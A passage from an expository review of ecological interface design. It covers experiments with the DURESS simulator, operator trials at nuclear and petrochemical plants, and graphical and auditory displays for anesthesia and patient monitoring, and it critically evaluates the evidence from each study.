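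A component's time constant, τ, measures how slowly it responds. By time t after a change of setting, a simple component has completed a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of its response, or about 95% after three time constants. A heater with its normal time constant of 15 seconds reaches 95% in about 45 seconds. If the time constant is multiplied by 10, it takes seven and a half minutes. An operator who turns up the heater, sees little happen and turns it up again will probably overshoot the target.

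Sixteen engineering students took part, eight with each display. All had taken between one and three courses in fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and the researchers used a test of cognitive style to balance the groups. Each student ran the plant for about 25 hours, over 80 trials in four blocks of 20. In every trial, they had 30 minutes to start the plant and hold both temperatures and both outflows on target for five consecutive minutes.

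The plant behaved normally in the first three blocks, apart from two trials near the beginning. In the last block, the researchers multiplied every time constant by 0.1, 1, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10, changing the factor unpredictably from trial to trial. They then compared each trial with its match in the third block. Completion times rose by an average of 24% with the P+F interface and 43% with the P interface, a statistically significant difference.

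The earlier studies lacked this interaction. It holds in minutes as well as percentages, because the P group was already slower in the third block when its times rose by 43%. The gap in the third block also shows that P+F helped in ordinary trials, an effect Pawlak and Vicente had not found.

The table shows how the measures changed between the third and fourth blocks, for this experiment and for the one that followed.

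| Average change from block 3 to block 4 | P+F, changed plant | P, changed plant | P+F, high-level graphics distorted | P+F, low-level graphics distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | +24% | +43% | +33% | +14% |
| Time to first reach all four targets | +93% | +99% | +41% | +27% |
| Time spent oscillating around the targets | +58% | +112% | +228% | +110% |
| Number of oscillations | −10% | −6% | +190% | +51% |
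| Largest deviation beyond the targets | −26% | +51% | +15% | +24% |

With the changed plant, both groups took about twice as long as before to reach the targets for the first time, but people with P then spent much longer stabilizing the plant. P+F probably helped because the slope of a funnel's line shows how fast a reservoir is gaining or losing energy, so an operator can turn down the heater before the temperature reaches its target. With P, the operator has to judge the rate from the temperature itself. In the third block, however, people with P strayed less far beyond the targets than people with P+F, and in the fourth block there was no significant difference on this measure.

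The disturbance was also only mildly novel. Participants had already worked with a slow plant and a fast one in their first four trials, and with six factors spread over 20 trials, some must have come up several times. Nothing broke, and the plant's physical laws and final settings stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that P+F helps people cope with a plant whose speed keeps changing, but weaker evidence that it helps with a single surprise like the one the crew faced at Three Mile Island.

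### Did the two groups control the plant differently?

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente thought P+F had an advantage because people using it would aim for the right balances of mass and energy and use whatever valve settings produced them, which the researchers call higher-level control. People with P would tend to repeat a fixed sequence of settings and do badly when that sequence no longer suited the plant.

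To test this, the researchers treated each trial as a path through a space of variables. One space contained the amounts and flows of mass and energy, and another the settings of the valves, pumps and heaters. If someone's paths were similar from trial to trial in the first space but varied in the second, they were keeping the mass and energy balances constant and adjusting the equipment.

The results were in the expected direction but were not statistically significant. In the last block, six of the eight people with P+F had below-median variability in mass and energy, compared with two of the eight with P. The numbers were reversed for equipment settings (p = 0.13 for each difference). With groups of this size, a split of seven against one would have been significant (p ≈ 0.01). The evidence for the difference in performance is therefore stronger than the evidence for its explanation.

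The participants' written instructions give the explanation some further support. Before the first trial, after the 60th and after the 80th, they wrote instructions that would let a stranger run the plant as they did. After the 60th trial, everyone described a single method. After the 80th, all eight people with P+F described adjusting their method to the plant's speed, and four gave separate instructions for normal, slow and fast plants. One advised keeping the heaters below 5 at first when the plant was fast, and pushing every control to its extreme when the plant was slow. Three or four of the people with P described adjusting their method (the paper gives both figures), but none gave separate instructions for all three speeds.

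Two of the eight people using the P interface coped relatively well with the changed plant. They had calculated how to set each heater in proportion to demand. One of them would heat reservoir 1 to about 33 °C before reducing the heater to the calculated setting, and reminded the reader that "whatever we do, the result will appear a bit later".

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente conclude that people can make up for missing information by calculation if the calculation is easy enough. It was easy here because the target temperatures never changed. The rule also happened to suit the disturbance, which slowed the heaters but didn't change the output needed. If the incoming water had been warmer, the rule would have given the wrong output.

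### Distorting the graphics

In the second experiment, 16 different people used P+F throughout, again with 25 hours of practice each. This time the plant never changed, but in the last block the researchers altered the scales of the graphics unpredictably from trial to trial.

The experimenters distorted the high-level graphics for eight people and left the scales for individual components unchanged. The inflow and outflow bars of each balance no longer shared a scale, so a vertical line no longer meant that the two were equal. The other eight people saw distorted component scales and unchanged balances. The changes were physically the same size in both groups. If people were running the plant by watching the shapes of the balances, distorting those shapes should do more harm than distorting the component scales.

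Completion times rose by 33% with distorted high-level graphics and by 14% with distorted low-level ones, a statistically significant difference. The group with distorted high-level graphics also oscillated far more around the targets. However, both groups slowed down significantly, so people were using the component readings too.

The evidence on control style was mixed. Variability in mass and energy was above the median for six people with distorted balances and two with distorted component scales, but this difference was again not significant (p = 0.13). The difference in equipment settings was much clearer. Everyone in the low-level group varied their settings more than anyone in the high-level group (p = 0.0002). But part of this difference may have followed directly from the manipulation, because someone who always moves a valve's marker to the same place on the screen will produce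 a different setting whenever the scale changes.

Before the distortion, 15 of the 16 participants described using the high-level graphics, for example by keeping the line between inflow and outflow vertical. Afterwards, seven of the eight people whose balances were intact still did so, compared with three of the eight whose balances were distorted. The other five people in the distorted group relied on trial and error or on particular ways of setting the components.

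Two people in the high-level group seemed unaffected. Like the two successful users of P, they had resorted to calculation. One ran both heaters at maximum until the temperatures were within a degree or so of the target, then switched to the settings given by the same rule.

### Is it the information or the picture?

Vicente and Rasmussen used the memory results from 1991 to argue that the extra information itself helped. After normal and faulty runs, people remembered the functional variables, those in the mass and energy balances, better with P+F than with P. People who remembered these variables accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, whereas memory for the physical variables had no significant relation to diagnosis.

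People remembered the runs that broke the laws of physics significantly worse, even though the P+F display looked just the same during them. Vicente and Rasmussen cite this as evidence that the P+F graphics were not simply more memorable, and it is a good argument. The shapes may still have mattered, since people may have needed them to take in the balances in half a minute. The comparison with P was also unequal, because P showed only equipment settings and goal variables, and its users had to infer many of the values that Vicente then asked them to recall.

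The experiment with the changed plant cannot separate the effect of the information from the effect of the graphics, because the P group had neither. Showing the rate at which each reservoir was gaining energy as a number might have helped people stabilize the plant just as well as a sloping line.

The distortion experiment comes closer, because everyone had the same kinds of information and only the graphics changed. It shows that practised users depended on the shapes. But the distorted balance replaced a helpful shape with a misleading one. After 60 trials in which a vertical line meant that inflow equalled outflow, people had to stop trusting it. Some of the 33% may come from having to break that habit, which a person who had never seen the graphics would not have formed.

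A third display, with the balances as plain numbers and no funnels, would have separated the effects more cleanly. Comparing it with P would measure the value of the information, and comparing it with P+F would measure the value of the graphics. People would need to practise with all three from the start, and then face the same change in the plant. The distinction matters in practice because adding a few calculated numbers to an existing control-room screen costs much less than redesigning the screen around new graphics and retraining everyone who uses it.

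## Trials with professional operators in nuclear and petrochemical plants

The DURESS experiments left open whether ecological displays would help professional operators, who run far larger plants and have years of practice with conventional displays. To find out, several groups installed ecological displays on simulators of real plants and recruited working operators to use them.

### Six crews at Halden

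The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, has a laboratory for testing control rooms. One of its simulators reproduces Forsmark 3, a Swedish boiling water reactor. Water boils in the reactor itself, and the steam drives a turbine. A condenser cooled by seawater turns the steam back into water, which pumps return to the reactor. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of this circuit, which the researchers call the secondary side.

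Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, compared three sets of displays:

- Traditional displays reproduced the station's original wall panels on computer screens, as mimic diagrams.
- Advanced displays kept these diagrams and added some configural graphics and small trend charts that process experts had chosen.
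- Ecological displays followed EID for the secondary side. For the rest of the plant, operators used the traditional displays.

*Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor* (Lau and Jamieson, 2006) describes the analysis behind one of the ecological displays. The top level of the hierarchy is the condenser's purpose, which is to condense steam as efficiently as possible with the least pollution. The levels below it are the conservation of mass and energy, then processes such as pumping seawater, then the components. The analysts left out physical form, which means little in a simulator.

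Six licensed crews came from the station that the simulator copies. Each had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the results concern only the turbine operators, who ran the secondary side. Each crew trained for seven hours, then worked through six scenarios over two days. Three scenarios were "procedure-guided", with faults that the plant's procedures could resolve, and three were "knowledge-based", with unfamiliar faults that no procedure could resolve. Each crew used each set of displays once for each kind of scenario.

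The researchers scored the first five to ten minutes of each scenario, before any alarm, separately from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed. The separation matters because an alarm alerts an operator to a problem whatever else is on the screen. Suppose a tank is 60% full, loses 1% of its capacity each minute and has an alarm at 50%. The alarm sounds after ten minutes, but a display that compares inflow with outflow shows the imbalance at once.

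Before the trial, process experts listed what a good operator would do in each scenario and assigned up to three points to each item. An expert then watched the runs and awarded the points, so the scores measure how closely operators followed the experts' solution. The expert presumably knew which displays a crew was using, although writing the solutions in advance left less room for bias.

### An advantage before the first alarm

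Operators with the ecological displays did clearly better only before the first alarm in knowledge-based scenarios. In the other three situations, the differences between displays were negligible. This three-way interaction between display, kind of scenario and phase was significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variance in scores.

This result is encouraging for EID because these operators had neither an alarm nor a procedure to follow. The advanced displays also had configural graphics, but process experts had chosen them without a work domain analysis, and those displays gave no such advantage. This suggests that adding graphics to a mimic diagram is not enough, though the two sets of displays differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

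EID's theory also predicts an advantage after the alarm, when operators have to find the cause of an unfamiliar fault and devise a response. Lau and colleagues expected this advantage but did not find it. They suggest that the later phase involved less problem solving because operators spent part of it carrying out plans they had already made. They also point out that operators worked the controls in the same way with all three sets of displays, so the ecological displays offered nothing new for taking action. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. The alarm displays were also identical in every condition, so they may have guided all the operators to much the same places once the alarms started.

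All these scores include an adjustment for workload. An operator with a great deal to do in a few minutes may score badly with any display, and the researchers wanted to measure support for problem solving separately from that. After each phase, operators rated how difficult the work had been. If S is an operator's score, W the rated difficulty, W̄ the average difficulty, and b the change in score that goes with one extra point of difficulty, then

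adjusted score = S − b · (W − W̄)

If each extra point of difficulty lowers scores by 0.2 on average, an operator who scores 2.0 in a phase rated one point harder than average gets an adjusted score of 2.2.

This adjustment is a problem because a display can improve performance by making the work easier. One of the five workload questions asked about ambiguous displays and missing information. The researchers found that workload appeared better with the ecological and advanced displays than with the traditional ones, so the adjustment may have removed part of the benefit it was meant to isolate. The adjusted scores compare the displays at equal perceived difficulty, but a plant owner would also want to see the unadjusted comparison.

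The main finding rests on a small sample of six crews, with one score per crew for each set of displays. Comparing each crew with itself largely cancels out differences in skill between crews. But a crew would recognise a fault it had already seen, so it had to use each set of displays on a different fault. The researchers rotated the pairings of displays and faults across crews to balance this. With only three knowledge-based scenarios, one fault that happened to suit the ecological displays could still have had a large influence.

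The operators in the ecological condition also had to switch between two styles of display, and nobody knows how much this hindered them. Lau and colleagues accept that mixing styles is not ideal for an experiment, but note that it is typical of industry.

### What the crews knew about the plant

The Halden team also measured situation awareness, or how well operators understand what the plant is doing and what it will do next. Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo led this analysis. Operators had better awareness with the ecological displays than with traditional ones in scenarios beyond the plant's design basis, where they could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios within the design basis. Burns and her colleagues concluded that designers should supplement ecological displays with task-based ones for work that follows procedures.

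In *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, a master's-level account of the same six crews, Kwok (2007) reached a more cautious conclusion. Awareness was moderate to good, and operators new to the ecological displays had awareness comparable to that of operators using traditional displays. Kwok measured awareness with a questionnaire about the state of the plant, open questions, and the bias in operators' ratings of their own awareness.

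The two conclusions can both be true, because Kwok's summary gives an overall comparison, while Burns's analysis separates scenarios with procedures from those without. Suppose operators scored 70 with ecological displays and 60 with traditional ones in the scenarios without procedures, but 62 and 70 in those with procedures. The averages would be 66 and 65, nearly equal even though the displays had opposite effects in the two kinds of scenario. The choice of measure may also have contributed to the different conclusions. A real dispute is unlikely, since Kwok co-wrote Burns's analysis.

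Kwok expected awareness to improve with more training and experience. That is reasonable, because the crews had used the ecological displays for hours and conventional ones for years, but it still needs to be tested with operators who have had long practice with the ecological displays.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2012), in *Empirical research on an ecological interface design for improving situation awareness*, tested a display for the reactor side of a plant, which the Halden displays had not covered. Three experienced operators used a partial simulator, first with mimic displays alone and then with an ecological display added. Their situation awareness was better with the ecological display. Three people are too few to establish much, and an added display gives operators more information as well as a different way of presenting it. However, a plant would probably also introduce such a display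 by adding it to the existing screens.

### Holding the water level at Leningrad

A trial at the Leningrad nuclear plant in Russia concerned one difficult job, controlling the water level in the drum-separators by hand. The plant's reactors send a mixture of boiling water and steam into four of these horizontal cylinders, each about 30 metres long, where the steam separates from the water. The steam goes to the turbines, and pumps supply feedwater to replace it. If the water level in a drum goes too high or too low, the protection system cuts the reactor's power or shuts the reactor down. An automatic controller normally holds the level, but operators take over when it fails and when the reactor runs at low power.

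Adding feedwater to the drum can lower the level at first, and Anokhin and Ivkin, in *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, describe how this leads operators to add too much. When the level falls, the operator adds feedwater. The feedwater is much cooler than the contents of the drum, so some of the steam bubbles collapse, the mixture shrinks, and the level falls further, which prompts the operator to add still more. After one pass through the reactor the extra water has heated up, and the level rises so sharply that it may cross the upper limit even if the operator cuts the flow immediately.

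The ecological display resembles the funnel in DURESS. Its top bar shows the steam leaving each drum, and the bottom bar the combined flows of water. The display also plots the level over the past three minutes and a forecast for the next three. As the level nears a limit, a counter shows how much time the operator has left to act.

Six licensed operators each dealt with seven disturbances, first with the conventional panels and then with the ecological display, for a total of 42 pairs of runs. Operators responded sooner with the ecological display in 92% of the pairs and finished sooner in 80%. The protection system activated eight times with the conventional panels, including four full shutdowns. It activated twice with the ecological display and did not shut the reactor down either time.

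These are large differences on a measure that matters to a plant, but everyone faced each disturbance with the conventional panels first. They had therefore already practised it when they used the new display, which weakens the comparison. There were also only ten protection events. If each had been equally likely with either display, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

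It is also hard to know which part of the display helped. Operators using the conventional equipment walked between the control desk and meters on the panels behind it, and stopped adjusting the flow while they read the meters. With the ecological display, they could stay at the desk and keep working the controls. An ordinary screen with the same readings in one place would also have spared them the walking, and a forecast could have helped even without the balance graphic.

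The benefit was smaller when the automatic controller failed. In the four simpler exercises, operators knew that the controller was off. In the three realistic scenarios, it was on at the start, and operators could not immediately tell whether its commands were wrong, so they waited. The display showed the state of the water but did not directly show when the controller's commands were inconsistent with it. Anokhin and Ivkin recommend adding logic that checks the commands against the behaviour of the water level.

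They also found a problem with the balance line. The line correctly shows the flow that would restore the balance, but not how quickly to reach it. An operator who raises the flow straight to the line from far below may set off the fall and surge described above. The forecast should warn the operator, but people under time pressure may ignore it. The proposed remedy is a second line that marks a safe intermediate target, similar to the flight director that guides a pilot.

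Plant engineers understood this job thoroughly, and the disturbances came from events that had happened before or that designers could easily list. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that an ecological display speeds up demanding manual control than that it helps with unforeseen events.

### Petrochemical operators and task information

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto had already tested the method in the petrochemical industry. In *Ecological interface design for petrochemical process control* (2003), he designed two new interfaces for a production process and compared them with the operators' existing displays. Lau and colleagues considered his experiment the most representative of industrial settings up to that time, because licensed operators used an ecological interface in a full-scope simulator.

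The first was a standard ecological interface, based only on an analysis of the system. The second combined that analysis with an analysis of the operators' tasks, which no earlier ecological interface for an industrial system had done. A task analysis adds what the operator is trying to do at a given point, such as bringing a vessel up to temperature, and which readings to check before the next step. *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design* (Jamieson, Miller and colleagues, 2007) follows one such design from the separate analyses to a single set of information requirements.

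Professional operators used the interfaces to watch for, diagnose and respond to several types of process event. Those using the standard ecological interface completed trials faster and took fewer control actions than those using the existing displays. Those using the combined interface did too, and they also diagnosed faults better and earned higher performance scores.

Finishing sooner with fewer actions suggests that operators made better-targeted adjustments, although an operator who overlooks a fault may also take few actions. More surprisingly, diagnosis improved here only with the interface that included task information, whereas in the DURESS experiments better diagnosis was one of the main benefits of an ecological display.

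Professional operators may need a display that fits how they already work before they can make full use of the balances. The task information may also have produced most of the benefit by itself. A fourth interface, with task information added to the existing displays, would have helped to separate these explanations. Jamieson later published the assessment in a journal as *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (2007), alongside the paper on how the team had combined the analyses.

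This result agrees with the Halden finding that ecological displays gave no advantage when procedures applied, and with the Leningrad proposal for an intermediate target. In each case, operators needed some guidance on what to do as well as a display of the plant's constraints.

### Why few plants have adopted the method

EID researchers often blame slow adoption on a lack of evidence. Lau and Jamieson thought the shortage of realistic studies might hold EID back in conservative, heavily regulated industries such as nuclear power. Six years later, Kim and colleagues still gave this shortage as the reason the nuclear industry had not adopted EID.

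More trials would probably help, but evidence and regulation can't fully explain why designers keep to conventional displays, because designers of refinery control rooms kept to them too. For *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations*, researchers visited three refineries with different control systems. All three systems supplied data that operators had to combine for themselves, and none helped them make decisions.

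Part of the reason is that every plant already has piping and instrumentation diagrams, and designers can draw a mimic display almost directly from them. The ASM Consortium, an industry group concerned with abnormal situations, observed that designers have traditionally taken the content of displays from these diagrams. An ecological display first requires a model of the plant's purposes and balances. An analyst with no background in nuclear power needed about three person-months to model the condenser systems at Halden, plus ten days of an expert's time. If the turbine and feedwater systems each took as long, the secondary side alone would need about nine person-months before anyone drew a display. An experienced analyst would be faster, and the expense would be small compared with the cost of a power station, but a mimic display doesn't require this work.

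The OECD Halden Reactor Project's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes* (2013) reports that American nuclear plants had replaced analogue instruments with digital ones mostly piecemeal, because larger changes carried technical, regulatory and economic risks. Piecemeal replacement suits a design with one indicator for each sensor, but it makes a mass balance hard to display because some of the flows may still be on separate analogue instruments.

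*Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, a review published 25 years after the method was introduced, discusses usability concerns and misconceptions that arose from its authors' own designs and those of others. Plant owners also had alternatives to ecological interface design. Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* describes a programme to give operators earlier warning of trouble, run by a Honeywell-led consortium of chemical and refining companies, specialist firms and universities.

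Related ideas have reached control rooms through large wall displays. Operators at ordinary computer screens see one small part of the plant at a time and can lose track of the whole, which researchers call the keyhole effect. The Halden group responded with "information rich design", which fits more information into each picture and arranges it in patterns that operators can recognise at a glance. The group first developed this for offshore oil and gas production, and a wall-sized display shows the process on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform.

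Unlike EID, information rich design starts by condensing the information on existing displays. A wall display designed this way may therefore make those readings much easier to take in but omit a balance that nobody had thought to show.

Halden's "function-oriented displays" are closer to EID in this respect. Their designers divide the plant into functions by asking how the plant achieves each function and why it needs it, much as an analyst does with means-ends links. One version for a boiling water reactor shows the reactor, turbine, condenser and power operation as four circles. Each circle has a sector for every step from cold shutdown to full power, and a sector turns grey when only some of its conditions hold. The operator can select a grey sector to see which condition is missing. The display gives a quick overview of a known sequence, but a fault outside that sequence may not change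 any sector.

In 2013 the OECD Halden Reactor Project connected its two reactor simulators to the Idaho National Laboratory, where 45 touchscreens can reproduce the control panels of different American plants. Utilities could try new displays there without altering a working control room or interrupting training. The project expected most utilities to add digital screens to their existing boards rather than replace them.

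Hugo, Gertman and Joe (2014), in *A Framework for Human Performance Criteria for Advanced Reactor Operational Concepts*, used work domain analysis to help set out what advanced reactors would require of their operators. This applies the method at an earlier stage than display design, when designers can still decide which variables the plant will measure.

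## Displays for anesthesia and patient monitoring

Engineers can decide what a new reactor will measure, but designers of medical displays have to work with the body as it is. Otherwise, an anesthesiologist's job resembles a plant operator's. During surgery, the anesthesiologist uses drugs, fluids and a ventilator to keep the patient's breathing, circulation and oxygen within limits, and has to notice quickly when something goes wrong. The standard patient monitor also resembles an old control panel, with a number for each sensor and often a moving trace.

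### A system that nobody designed

EID depends on designers knowing how the system works. Sanderson (2006), in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays*, notes that clinicians have few sensors and that nobody fully knows how to model human physiology, let alone that of a particular patient. A resting heart rate of 45 may be normal for a cyclist but a warning sign in someone else. A display may have to calculate important variables from other readings, and the clinician may then be unable to tell a sensor fault from a change in the patient. Some false readings come from the surgery itself. In *Ecological Interface Design for Anaesthesia Monitoring* (Watson, Russell and Sanderson, 2000), an anesthetist reports that the heart monitor's alarm went off every time the surgeon used an electrical cutting tool.

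The body also controls itself. When a patient bleeds, the heart beats faster and the blood vessels tighten, which can keep blood pressure near normal for some time. Steady pressure is then misleading, as the pressurizer level was at Three Mile Island. Patients are often in intensive care because these internal controls have failed, so a model that leaves them out omits much of what clinicians are treating. According to Sanderson, this led Miller to propose a different form of work domain analysis, based partly on how the body regulates itself. Early displays built on it gave promising results.

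Anesthesia staff also spend little time looking at the monitor. *Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring With Peripheral Vision* (2019) cites studies in which they looked at it for about 5% of a procedure, and less often when they were busy. A shape that makes a problem obvious at a glance doesn't help clinicians while they are looking elsewhere, such as when inserting a breathing tube.

### From the cells' oxygen down to the heartbeat

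*Work domain analysis of patient monitoring in the operating room* (1998) describes a model of the patient as a work domain, based on medical literature, talks with anesthesiologists, observation of operations and simulator sessions. In *Modeling a medical environment*, Hajdukiewicz et al. (2001) argue that traditional models of medical reasoning may be faithful to biology but still serve people poorly in unanticipated situations. They used an abstraction hierarchy to analyze a critical event in the operating room, and mapped the sensors, controls and medical roles onto the hierarchy.

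Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, describe a hierarchy that Effken and colleagues used for a display of oxygen management. It has four levels:

- Purpose: supplying the cells with oxygen.
- Balance: the oxygen that the blood delivers and the oxygen that the body consumes.
- Processes: the blood's oxygen saturation, its hemoglobin, and cardiac output, which is the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute.
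- Physiology: heart rate, stroke volume (the blood pumped by each beat), the pressures in the vessels and their resistance to flow.

Equations connect these levels. The simplest is

cardiac output = heart rate × stroke volume

A heart that beats 70 times a minute and pumps 70 millilitres a beat has an output of 4.9 litres a minute. If bleeding reduces the stroke volume to 49 millilitres, the heart must beat 100 times a minute to maintain that output. If drugs hold it at 80 beats a minute, the output falls by a fifth, to 3.9 litres.

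Blood pressure may not reveal the loss. If one neglects the small pressure in the veins,

mean arterial pressure = cardiac output × resistance

If cardiac output falls by a fifth and the vessels tighten enough to raise resistance by a quarter, blood pressure stays the same. A clinician who knows only the pressure can't work out the output or the resistance, much as an operator can't find a leak without an outflow reading.

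Saturation can also mislead, because it can stay the same while oxygen delivery falls. A gram of hemoglobin carries about 1.34 millilitres of oxygen when full. With 150 grams of hemoglobin per litre and a saturation of 98%, a litre of blood carries about 197 millilitres, so a cardiac output of 4.9 litres a minute delivers about 965 millilitres of oxygen a minute. If the team replaces the lost blood with clear fluid, output returns to 4.9 litres but hemoglobin is diluted to 90 grams per litre. Delivery drops to about 580 millilitres a minute, while the monitor still shows 98%. A resting adult uses around 250 millilitres a minute, so the cells still have enough oxygen, but the patient has lost much of the reserve.

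A display needs the cardiac output to show these balances. Andrade and colleagues note that some displays got such values from a pulmonary artery catheter, which most anesthesiologists do not use routinely. A work domain model can therefore identify a variable that clinicians need but cannot readily get.

### Simulated emergencies

In *Evaluation of a cardiovascular display in a high fidelity simulator*, Drews, Agutter and colleagues (2003) tested a graphic that shows the circulation as a pipe. Its segments follow the blood from the veins through the lungs and heart to the arteries. The height of each segment shows its value, and the colour changes from blue to red as the blood picks up oxygen. Twenty anesthesiologists took over care of an instrumented mannequin, ten with the graphic and ten with the same values as numbers. Both groups also had a standard monitor.

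In one scenario, the patient lost 1.5 litres of blood during prostate surgery and developed myocardial ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. People with the graphic detected the ischemia two minutes sooner and began treatment after 2.5 minutes instead of 4.9. The groups did not differ significantly in the other scenario, a reaction to mismatched blood during a hip replacement. Participants had overlooked changes in the parts of the graphic showing the blood vessels' resistance, and the designers later made those parts more conspicuous.

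This comparison separates the effects of information and form better than the DURESS experiments did, because the control group saw the same values as numbers. The advantage in the ischemia scenario therefore probably came from the graphical form. However, the observers who recorded the participants' actions knew which display each person had. In a follow-up with 16 participants, the experts who judged performance did not know this, and they rated people with the graphic higher in three of the five scenarios analysed.

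In *Evaluation of two new ecological interface approaches for the anesthesia workplace*, Jungk et al. (2000) added a display of 35 variables to a simulator's ordinary monitors. Sixteen anesthetists each managed one case with the new display and one without it. In each case they had to identify an unexpected incident, either blood loss or a leak in the cuff that seals the breathing tube in the windpipe. The researchers used eye tracking to record what the anesthetists looked at, redesigned the display based on those recordings, and tried the new version with eight other anesthetists.

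| Displays | Cuff leak identified | Average time | Blood loss identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitors | 6 of 8 | 222 s | 8 of 8 | 217 s |
| Monitors and first new display | 7 of 8 | 65 s | 5 of 8 | 215 s |
| Monitors and redesigned display | 7 of 8 | 70 s | 8 of 8 | 147 s |

Andrade and colleagues describe the first version of the display as a failure, but it helped people find the cuff leak much faster. The three missed cases of blood loss are worrying, though three random misses among these 16 cases would all be in the same group one time in five. The redesigned version did better on blood loss, but the second test had no control group, so its anesthetists may have been quicker than those in the first test regardless of the display.

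It is also doubtful that either display is ecological in the sense used for process plants. Jungk et al. describe the principle of EID as putting all the information needed for a decision on one display. But Sanderson treats work domain analysis as a defining requirement of EID and calls displays made without it configural graphics. By that standard, many medical displays "inspired by" EID, including the pipe, provide evidence about graphics but little about the EID method.

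Effken's oxygen display has a better claim to being ecological, since its designers began with a cognitive work analysis and arranged the screen by the four levels. Thirty-two intensive care nurses treated simulated patients with both this display and, for comparison, a set of separate bar charts. They started treatment no sooner with the ecological display, and their workload did not differ significantly. In an earlier experiment by Effken and colleagues, six experienced nurses and six students treated patients sooner and with fewer drugs when they used graphics that showed how the circulation's variables constrain one another. But the comparison display was a strip chart unlike the monitors that nurses normally use.

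Training may affect who benefits from graphical displays. In 1995 Gurushanthaiah and colleagues tested three formats from a commercial anesthesia machine: plain numbers, markers sliding on scales, and a hexagonal polar display. Thirteen anesthesia residents detected changes faster and more accurately with either graphic than with numbers. The format made no significant difference to five volunteers without medical training, but five people are too few to show that graphics don't help lay people. The difference between the groups resembles the result of the first DURESS experiment, in which experts gained most from the ecological display.

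The manufacturer later dropped the hexagon because very few customers used it. Drews and Westenskow (2006), in *The right picture is worth a thousand numbers*, still favour displays in which an abnormal reading distorts a symmetrical object and successful treatment restores its shape. But besides being unfamiliar, the hexagon could make an important change in one variable harder to see than an equally important change in another, because all its spokes had the same length.

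### What the clinical reviews found

Görges and Staggers (2008), in *Evaluations of physiological monitoring displays*, reviewed 31 studies, most of them comparing new displays with conventional ones. Participants detected problems or made decisions faster in 18 of the 31. Accuracy improved in 13 of the 19 studies that reported it, and perceived workload fell in 3 of 8. These counts favour the new displays, but the studies were small. Studies that gave each display to a different group averaged fewer than eight people per group. Twelve of the 31 came from the University of Utah, and 19 tested anesthesiologists, although nurses are the largest group of users.

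Andrade and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of displays tested on their intended users, and found faster responses in 12 and better accuracy or treatment in 10. However, a study can count as a success even if the display helped in only some scenarios. If researchers compare a new display with an equally good old one in five scenarios, with an independent test at the 5% level for each, the new display has about a 12% chance of appearing significantly better in at least one. Only three studies of graphical displays found an improvement in every scenario, and none of those three used a conventional monitor for comparison.

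Their other criticisms suggest that a fairer trial might find either a smaller or a larger benefit. Some control displays were worse than what clinicians normally have. In one experiment, the control group had to switch between four screens to find information that separate devices in a real operating theatre would show all at once. In another, everyone used the numerical display first and the graphical one second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. However, nearly all the studies gave participants no more than 45 minutes of training on the new display, while many participants had used conventional monitors for years.

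Andrade and colleagues also found that displays generally gave better results when clinicians had helped to design them. This suggests that a good display needs more than a sound model of the work domain. The finding is compatible with the view that a display should follow the domain instead of its users' beliefs, since clinicians can comment on a graphic's legibility without deciding which variables it contains.

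### Listening while looking elsewhere

Alarms are the usual way to reach a clinician who is not watching the screen. Watson and colleagues observed 42 operations at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and counted 1,358 alarm sounds, nearly two thirds of them repeats. Anesthetists acted to change the patient's state after 46 of the sounds, or 3.4%. While patients were waking up, only one of the 124 breaches of an alarm limit led to a response. Many alarms at that stage meant only that a sensor was disconnected.

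An alarm may be useful even if it only prompts a check that finds nothing to correct. But alarms often came too late to give anesthetists new information. In one operation, the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and breathing all began to fall. Before the alarms sounded, the anesthetist had noticed and had a finger ready to silence them. With the sound off, he then missed several flashing warnings while treating the patient.

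A continuous sound lets people follow a variable before it crosses a limit. The pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on the finger, beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the blood's oxygen saturation falls. Sanderson cites an experiment by Craven and McIndoe in which people detected falling oxygen faster with this changing pitch than with a fixed tone. But listeners are poor at judging the exact level. In a study by Morris and Mohacsi, anesthesiologists consistently overestimated the saturation and underestimated how much it had changed. The tone is best for alerting people to a change, after which they can look up the number.

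Watson and colleagues used a work domain analysis to decide what else to make audible. They modelled the heart and lungs at five levels and marked where each sensor takes its reading. Breathing rate, the volume of each breath and the carbon dioxide in exhaled air are separate measurements low in the hierarchy, but together they indicate how well the lungs are working. The researchers proposed combining these measurements in a continuous sound. They calculated that if continuous sounds had replaced the limit alarms for oxygen and breathing, the 42 operations would have had 710 alarm sounds instead of 1,358. Ten useful alarms would also have been lost, including seven that anesthetists had acted on, so the researchers did not recommend removing the alarms yet.

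Watson and Sanderson later tested a breathing sound of this kind alongside the oximeter's tone. Anesthetists judged the patient's state as accurately by sound alone as with a visual display, and with sound they did better on arithmetic problems given at the same time. In a similar comparison by Seagull and colleagues, people detected changes faster with the visual display but did the second task better with sound. Sound also reaches everyone in the room, whether or not they need it. Sanderson therefore wants designers to use the later phases of cognitive work analysis, including social organisation, to decide who should receive which information and when.

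### Avatars, and the evidence from real patients

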